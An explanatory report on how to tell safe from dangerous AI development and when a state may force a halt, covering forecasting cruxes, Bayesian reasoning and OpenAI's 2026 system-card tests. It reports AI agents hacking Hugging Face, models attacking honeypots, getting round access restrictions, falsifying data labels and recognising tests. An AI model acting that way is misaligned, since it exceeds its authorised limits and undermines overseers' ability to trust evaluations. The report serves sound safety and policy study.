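# Signs of safe or dangerous AI development, and the harm threshold for forcing a stop

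## What do a safe track, a dangerous track and a coercion threshold mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers disagree about where this work is heading. Some expect useful tools that people can control, while others expect systems that help attackers kill on a large scale or that escape human control. Governments face the question of what would have to happen, or come to light, before a state may order a company to stop, and whether it has happened already.

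Two events made this question pressing in 2026. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Proposals to let the state halt a model followed, and one was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

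Whether AI development is going well doesn't settle when a government may step in. Someone can believe it is going badly and still think that no government yet has the evidence to justify closing a laboratory. An optimist can want governments to have the power to do so in case things go badly.

### The two tracks

A track is the direction of AI development over several years. It depends on what AI systems can do, how well people can control and check them, and how well society withstands misuse. A track is safe if control, checking and society's defences keep up with capability, and dangerous if they fall behind.

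Control means that the developer can keep a system to what it is authorised to do and can switch it off. Checking means that somebody can find out whether the system is behaving well, which is harder if it does so only when observed. Society's defences are mostly ordinary practices, such as power companies repairing software flaws quickly and laboratory suppliers screening their orders.

Some papers use "on track" more narrowly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) imagines a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The first priority it sets is to keep evaluating whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans. This test covers only control, so it misses misuse, such as a customer using a well-controlled model to attack a water supply.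 *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes misuse among the choices facing lawmakers, and contrasts strengthening defences with weakening attackers.

Suppose two countries have AI systems that improve at the same speed. In both, the systems go from being able to do an hour of a skilled programmer's work to being able to do a month of it two years later.

In country A, inspectors plant faults in the systems to test their own methods. They used to find half the faults and now find nearly all. Operators rehearse shutting systems down, and utilities have cut the time they take to fix a new software flaw from two months to two days.

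In country B the inspectors find fewer faults than before, because the systems have learned to recognise tests (researchers call this evaluation awareness). Nobody has tried the off switch. Repairs still take two months.

Capability is growing at the same fast rate in both countries, yet A is on a safe track and B is on a dangerous one. B would still be on a dangerous track if growth slowed, as long as inspection there kept getting worse. Speed alone doesn't determine which track a country is on, but it matters because faster growth gives inspectors and utilities less time to catch up.

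A track is the direction of development, not the current level of danger, so country B may be on a dangerous track while its systems are still too weak to hurt many people. Control and capability have no common unit, so one has to judge whether control is keeping up with capability separately for each danger. Defences may hold against cyberattacks, for example, while they fall behind in biology.

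### Indicators, hazards, harms and near misses

An indicator is something observable whose value is more likely on one track than on the other. We can distinguish A from B by the share of planted faults that inspectors find, but not by the capability chart.

Existing lists of indicators focus heavily on capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic use, spending on computing, and abilities that bear on national security. Language models drafted the report under the direction of RAND's human researchers. The list is sensible for tracking how fast AI is advancing, which is its purpose, but an observer who had information on all five areas could still not know whether the country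 was A or B.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They recommend setting concrete points at which planners should rethink their assumptions, such as when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Evidence that is good enough to justify rethinking a plan may be far too weak to justify closing a company's product, which is a much bigger step.

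Harm is damage that has occurred, such as deaths, injuries, destroyed property or lost money. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI events, makes a similar distinction. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the OECD's methodology, in which an "incident" leads to harm and a "hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident.

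A near miss is an event that caused little harm but could have caused much more if circumstances had been slightly different. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Any of those cars could have killed a pedestrian who was crossing at the time. A car with the same fault that never leaves the garage is a hazard rather than a near miss, because no event has occurred yet.

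Public registers classify near misses differently. The AI Incident Database counts a "near harm event" as an incident, so it lists the Uber cars as Incident 8. The OECD's monitor puts hazards in a separate category. The literature is inconsistent too, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the OECD's reporting framework as using a definition that includes harm that very nearly happened. The monitor also uses language models to sort news stories, and some of the stories it includes describe a pattern rather than a single event. A count of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows who counted and what they included.

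*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how aviation and banking handle near misses. International Civil Aviation Organization rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules use near-miss data in risk management. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports that other security-critical sectors also treat the precursors of harm as incidents, and argues for doing the same with AI.

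The aviation comparison has a limit, though. The no-blame rule is meant to encourage people to report near misses. If a company expects an honest report to lead to a shutdown order, it has a reason to keep quiet, so using near misses to force a stop could mean that fewer are reported.

### How an observation shifts the odds

People with opposite views of AI can each take the same event as confirmation. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work out how far the event should have changed their views.

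The central quantity is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In the odds form of the rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Prior odds are the odds a person gives before the observation, and posterior odds are the odds the same person should give after it.

Suppose, for example, a doctor puts the odds that a patient has an infection at 1 to 20. The test comes back positive for 90% of infected people and 9% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. It raises the doctor's odds to 10 to 20, or 1 to 2, a probability of one third. A more sceptical colleague who began at 1 to 200 should end at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Both have reasoned correctly and moved by the same factor, but they still disagree about whether to start treatment.

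An event is evidence that things are going badly only if it is more likely when they are going badly than when they are going well. The second probability is easy to forget. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however alarming the event. One may multiply ratios together only when each observation adds independent information. Running the same faulty test twice on the patient does not justify a second factor of 10, because whatever caused the first error probably caused the second.

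The test's figures come from large numbers of patients whose true condition doctors later learned. But Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasts of AGI, because AGI has not arrived. We also have no finished cases of either track, so any likelihood ratio for them is a judgement. The formula is still useful because it makes people state that judgement where others can argue with it.

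### What a state can order

Bayes' rule tells people what to believe. It does not tell a government how sure it has to be before it acts, and that depends partly on what the government proposes to do. The measures run from mild to severe:

- A disclosure duty makes a company publish its safety findings or report incidents.
- An outside audit gives independent examiners access to the company's models and records.
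- A temporary pause suspends the release, use or training of a model for a fixed time, or until the company meets conditions.
- A shutdown takes a system that is already running out of service.
- A ban forbids a whole class of system, whoever builds it.

Proposals range from disclosure rules to prison terms. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, covers risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

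*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out an international version, a "Halt" on developing and deploying frontier AI everywhere. The Halt would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The paper distinguishes the Halt from the "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that a Halt would need. It argues that even people who reject the Halt should want the Off Switch, since humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. This seems right but incomplete, because anyone who fears abuse of that power will not consider the Off Switch harmless.

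The severity of an order also depends on what it covers. An order that covers only public release lets the company keep running the model internally, while one that covers training stops the company from building the next model.

In this report, "coercion threshold" means the level of evidence, risk or harm at which a state may halt a developer's work or product against the developer's will. It is not an established legal term. A forced pause requires meeting this threshold. Disclosure and audit duties are also compulsory, but they don't require meeting it because the work can continue under them.

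The US government crossed the coercion threshold on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

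The evidence behind the order is less clear. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and said that the one it had reviewed exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is an interested party's account. Still, Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It asked for a statutory process grounded in technical facts, and objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The objection is self-serving, but it is also a fair test of any threshold, because a threshold that every model fails is effectively a ban.

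Consent can be a matter of degree. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls, while keeping the option to reimpose them, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI formally consented, but a company may not consent entirely freely while its rival is under an order.

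### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the rule that tells a government, and the company, when a power comes into force. Current proposals and policies use four kinds:

- **Computing power:** the rule applies once a developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train a model, as in a 2025 Senate bill that, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make government testing compulsory above 10^26 operations.
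- **Capability:** the rule applies when testers find that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help to design a pathogen, whether or not harm has followed.
- **Foreseeable risk:** the rule applies when somebody shows that harm of a stated size is a real prospect, as in the draft AEGIS Act, Anthropic's own proposal, which The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes as requiring an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
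- **Realised harm:** the rule applies only after the harm has happened, as in one of the several grounds for an order in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, which is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The last two are both harm-based triggers, since each names an amount of harm. They require very different proof, because investigators can count deaths that have happened, but experts will dispute whether deaths are in prospect.

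Much of the argument over triggers is about how long to wait for better proof. A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training begins, but that figure is a poor guide to what the model will do. Deaths would be clear proof of danger, but a trigger that waits for them comes too late to save those people. For security matters, Sarma and colleagues would act on demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not it is on sale. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that calls for more evidence were used to encourage such neglect in past disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels.

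Whichever trigger lawmakers choose, they will probably have to write down a number or a list, and critics will call it arbitrary. LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with that criticism in its comments on a draft California report about frontier models, but points out that governments set speed limits even though 65 miles per hour is little different from 66. It expects the numbers for AI to need regular revision as the technology changes. Revision could be slow under the 2025 Senate bill, which would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems covered but require both houses of Congress to approve it before it took effect.

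## Which observations would separate the two tracks?

People who disagree about AI can settle the matter by observation only if they agree beforehand on what to look for. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people with opposite views and asked them to find events that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a test both sides would accept.

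### A search for cruxes

The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Under this narrow definition, a disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered.

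The 11 sceptics came from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, and two were experts in a relevant field. The organisers picked people who had explained their forecasts well. For the other side, they wanted 11 people likely to put that chance above 10%, and began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. These "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field.

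The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The organisers had selected for a much wider gap than usual, so neither group was a representative sample of its profession. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put extinction at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two sides argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent. On each call, both had to summarise the other's view. In a closing survey, each side's account of its opponents' best arguments largely matched what the opponents had written themselves, so simple misunderstanding probably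 doesn't explain the gap.

The calls also served to find "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's forecast for 2100. Nearly all of these questions had a deadline in 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and allowed about an hour each for four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

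They then scored each crux by its "value of information", the amount by which a person should expect the answer to improve their forecast. Write C for the crux event and U for the existential catastrophe:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q, and equals p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

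Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. If it did not, she would have to lower her forecast to 15.7%, because the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 20%. With base-10 logarithms, the crux scores about 0.0045, of which 0.0028 comes from the "yes" branch and 0.0017 from the "no" branch. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so the crux scores about 2% as much as the oracle.

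A crux therefore scores well only if it is both plausible and consequential. An event that would alarm everyone scores low if nobody expects it. The maximum score is also much lower for a sceptic, because someone who gives a probability of 0.1% is already almost certain of the answer and has little left to learn.

A related score, the "value of discrimination", is positive if two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and negative if they should expect to disagree more.

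### What would have moved each group

The table lists some of the strongest cruxes. The "risk" columns show the median forecast of existential catastrophe if the event happens. Sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned at about 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
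| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
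| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and about AI systems being observed seeking power, because many of them thought killing everyone would be very hard and gave little weight to theoretical arguments.

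Each group's most informative crux with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That makes sense for a forecaster, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason. But it is useless to a government as an indicator, because those colleagues would still need to observe something before they changed their minds.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030, whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed, and whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps by itself. The growth question may have failed because of its wording. Several participants thought 4% growth was not unusual by past standards, or that they would learn little about AI from it.

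The crux about copying, resources and shutdown was the best one for bringing the groups together. It named METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question was the strongest point of convergence.

Even so, it would not have brought them very close. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A "yes" would move them further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%. A "no" would barely change the sceptic's estimate and would lower the concerned participant's to 19.4%. Given how likely the pair thought each answer was, learning it should on average reduce their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage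 point. The organisers did not ask how people would respond to several cruxes at once, so the combined effect is unknown.

The question about alignment researchers would have widened the disagreement between the groups. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said their views would not change at all if those researchers became less worried. The concerned group would change their views a great deal if that happened, but they expected that it wouldn't, which would make them more worried.

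With only 11 people on each side, much of the ranking is noise, particularly among the sceptics. The concerned group also changed its answer to one question when it had more time. Participants had to imagine two AI disasters within three years, the second about ten times worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below the starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may not know how they would react to events like these.

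By the end of the project, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, rather than anything their opponents had said.

### Where the cruxes stand now

A question with a 2030 deadline can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until the deadline, so any early count of results will lean towards events that happened. This matters for the METR question, where the expected convergence came mainly from the concerned group growing calmer after a "no".

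The crux about disabling a power-seeking system has partly resolved. The organisers' list of qualifying behaviours includes hacking by an AI system on its own initiative, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents appears to fit. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, and stopping one run while keeping the model would be weak evidence of that. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 doesn't count because the government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was a jailbreak rather than power-seeking.

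If we call this crux a "yes" anyway, the median sceptic should now be at 0.2% and the median concerned participant at 30%, based on the participants' own 2023 figures.

Another crux was whether an AI, without being asked, would write software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. Sarma and colleagues report that AI tools already make AI researchers more productive, though people still direct the research. This is a step towards that event, which would be alarming because the AI would be acting without permission.

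Several of the important ones remain open:

- METR or a similar body would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. The Hugging Face break-in bears on this without being such a finding.
- The organisers would have to survey the superforecasters again in 2030.
- A war between major powers would have to begin by the start of 2029 to last a year before the deadline.
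- One question, on whether world output will jump 15% above its previous peak in a single year, runs until 2070. It was the most informative of all for the concerned group, although participants could not agree whether such growth would be a good sign or a bad one.

### Why shared evidence can leave a large disagreement

Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 20% see the same event and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 5. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%. The concerned person's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%. Both have updated correctly, and the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

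More evidence of the same kind does bring them together eventually, provided that each event is independent of the others:

| Events with a likelihood ratio of 5 | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 56% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86% | 84 |
| 3 | 11% | 97% | 86 |
| 4 | 38% | 99% | 61 |
| 5 | 76% | 99.9% | 24 |

The concerned person's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's in every row. The gap in percentage points narrows only when the concerned person's probability is already close to 100%.

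Reassuring evidence narrows the gap faster. An event five times more likely if no catastrophe is coming would lower the concerned person's estimate from 20% to just under 5% and the sceptic's from 0.1% to 0.02%. This is why the METR question was expected to narrow the gap mainly if the answer was "no".

So far the two people have agreed about what the event means, but real opponents often don't. In the 2023 forecasts, a "yes" on the METR question would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, implying a likelihood ratio of about 10, and leave the median concerned participant at 25%, a ratio of about 1. These ratios are rough because medians don't describe any single person. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean danger was closer. Others thought it would be good news that testers had caught the problem by 2030, and for some the two effects cancelled out.

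People also picture different events when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system that resists a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while a doubter may imagine a harmless case that technically fits the wording. They might agree if they saw the actual event, but their forecasts can't show that.

Part of the dispute is about dates far beyond 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. When a very bad outcome was defined to include a halving of the population or a collapse in human wellbeing, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of AI causing one within the next thousand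 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 has little reason to change their view if few warning signs appear by 2030, or even if a fair number do.

People with different forecasts can still support the same policies. One participant argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high. Persuading everybody to accept one probability may therefore be unnecessary, as well as very slow.

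### The 2026 indicator table

Sarma and colleagues asked instead how planners could tell how fast AI is advancing and which theory of its progress is right. For each of their five areas, they describe the current state, what to monitor and what a change would mean.

| Area | State in early 2026 | What to monitor | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Models match experts on some tests that resist memorisation, but are well below them on more novel tasks | Scores on tests built to reward generalisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
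| Automation of AI research | Tools reportedly raise productivity; people direct strategy and form new hypotheses | Share of research tasks largely automated; AI's part in new lines of research | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic use | Some workers are more productive; national statistics show no effect yet | Productivity by skill level; use beyond pilot projects | How far economic change lags behind capability |
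| Spending on computing | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Cost of training runs; whether more computing still buys more capability | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Abilities that bear on national security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Tests by the appropriate agencies | Whether knowledge is turning into the ability to act |

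The second column now looks outdated. Within months of its publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with a limited ability to carry out complex operations alone.

The table also tracks the speed of progress rather than its safety. The 2023 cruxes suggest that this matters, because US economic growth up to 2030 and several capability milestones did little to change either group's view of the danger.

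Sarma and colleagues oppose using these indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute what a result means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

Their own work shows how the meaning of a score can be disputed. The table cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to defeat memorisation, as a task on which models are well below expert level. An earlier chapter of the same work puts a Google model at roughly 85% on it in February 2026, and leaves open whether such scores reflect better abstract reasoning or better ways of handling this kind of puzzle. That score would have triggered a tripwire set at 80%, and people would immediately have argued about whether it should have.

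The point about circumstances is also persuasive. If a model turns out to be good at hacking, a government might want to respond differently depending on whether the model is kept inside a company or anyone can download it.

Their argument from experience, that past milestones changed policy little, is weaker. They don't claim that any government had promised to act at those milestones, so the record shows what happens without tripwires. It could even support setting tripwires, because without a prior commitment people can explain away each threshold as AI crosses it.

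A middle course is to commit in advance to what an observation would mean, without committing to a response. The 2023 participants did this when they wrote down how much each event would change their views. Sarma and colleagues come close with their set points for rethinking plans, another of which is AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. An official who has written down a likelihood ratio will find it harder to claim afterwards that the event was to be expected.

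### Four tests of a good indicator

The two projects, with their failures as well as their successes, suggest four tests:

- The indicator should take different values on the safe track and the dangerous one.
- People should be able to measure it before the harm it warns of.
- It should be hard to game.
- The party being judged should not control it.

The timing of an observation matters. The "warning shot" in the 2023 question is an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion in damage within three days. Such an event would be hard to fake and no company could hide it, but thousands of people may be dead before anyone can use it as evidence.

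Public benchmark scores are the most familiar candidate, but they separate the two tracks poorly. They are available before any harm occurs, but they measure capability, which can grow equally fast on both tracks. Developers also have strong reasons to train towards them. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, on which the best models went from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. Researchers later found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the test in training. Meta once entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of a model, not the version it released. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

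The share of AI research done by AI systems is a more useful candidate. It gives early warning, because automated research could leave inspectors and lawmakers less time to respond. But it doesn't separate the two tracks by itself, since the same automation could speed up safety work. Companies can also manipulate the figure fairly easily, by counting every task an AI touched if they want to impress investors, or only the tasks an AI finished alone if they fear regulation.

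Its worst result is on control. Sarma and colleagues regard the leading laboratories as best placed to measure automation, and expect outsiders' estimates from indirect signs to be far less reliable. They also expect companies to be reluctant to publish the figure, for fear of competitors and regulators. They suggest a common method of measurement, agreed by the industry or arranged by government. That would make the numbers comparable, but the companies would still be assessing themselves unless somebody else could check the records.

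The METR question about copying, resources and shutdown is the best of the three. Whether a system can evade shutdown depends on how well people control it as well as on its capability. But the wording is ambiguous. A program that rents servers and keeps spare copies of itself is much less worrying than one that can break into a guarded data centre, yet both might be said to evade shutdown. Evaluators can test for the ability in a realistic simulation before anybody is hurt, and they set the standard themselves, but they depend on the developer for access to its best models.

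The difficulty with this test is that its results can be gamed downward, whereas benchmark scores are gamed upward. A developer wants its model to fail, and a model that recognises the test may hold back. A "yes" would therefore be hard to dismiss, but a "no" could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators missed it. Yet the 2023 participants expected most of the agreement from this question to come from a "no".

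## What would show that AI systems are safe?

Evidence of danger is usually an event, such as a break-in, while evidence of safety is mostly a list of harmful events that did not happen. A longer list is stronger evidence, but its strength also depends on whether the tests resembled real use and whether the testers would have noticed a failure.

### The rule of three

If an AI system has a chance p of failing on each test run, and the runs are independent, the chance that testers see no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n.

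To find the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After n test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 clean runs, that limit is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were close to the limit and customers ran the system a million times a day, there would be about 1,000 failures daily. That might be tolerable if each one spoiled a spreadsheet, but not if any one of them could start an epidemic. To be 95% confident of less than one failure a year at that volume, testers would need about 1.1 billion clean runs.

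OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test large enough to apply the rule to. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks on which its employees had used its coding agent and had the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final step. An AI monitor then rated the results from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan.

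Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, but neither received any at level 4. By the rule of three, level 4 behaviour could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks, or 55 times a day at a million tasks a day. At the observed rate, that many tasks would also produce about 630 level 3 flags a day. These are OpenAI's ratings of its own model, and the company treats them mainly as a guide to risk inside OpenAI, since outside customers set different tasks.

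The rule is valid only when the test runs are comparable with real use, and small differences can make it fail. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none, which puts the rate below 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that limit.

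Independence matters too. Three thousand runs of nearly the same task are closer to one test than to 3,000.

### What behavioural tests can show

Behavioural tests record what a model does in situations that the testers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but somebody has to encounter each new kind of failure before a test can be built from it.

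OpenAI built another test after the break-in at Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task that would also yield an answer. Astra never went after the honeypot, and OpenAI cited this result in its launch announcement when it called Astra its most aligned model. The system card cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises, so a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

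The table compares the two models on this and other measures.

| Measure from OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot, at maximum reasoning effort | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction, at maximum reasoning effort | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
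| Received a flag at level 3 or above in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed evaluation awareness in simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first four rows are good news. OpenAI built the warnings test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the answers. The honeypot test measured actions that investigators can check, so it doesn't depend on believing what the model wrote. The last two rows are bad news because they make it harder to know how far to trust good results.

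### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness was growing before Astra. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI examined in 2025, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. When Apollo tested Astra in 2026, it found awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 showed it in 27.7% at the same high setting. All these figures come from the models' written reasoning, so they exclude cases where a model recognized a test without writing that down.

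Passing safety tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the tests and behave well during them. Suppose a safe model passes a set of tests 99% of the time, and a dangerous model that behaves as usual passes 10% of the time. The safe model is then about ten times as likely to pass, a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the dangerous model recognises the tests half the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 55% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.8. If it always recognises them, passing is almost no evidence of safety, however many tests developers run.

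Apollo similarly did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days. Rodriguez (2026) claims in a podcast episode on slowing down AI that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo's statement was narrower, and concerned only what one short set of tests could prove.

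Nobody yet knows how much awareness of being tested changes Astra's behaviour. In simulated coding tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer level 3 flags for Astra than for Sol, so visible awareness does not explain the improvement. OpenAI also checked how realistic its simulation was by asking an AI judge to pick the real record from a pair. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%. Replaying real work seems more promising than inventing scenarios, because it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

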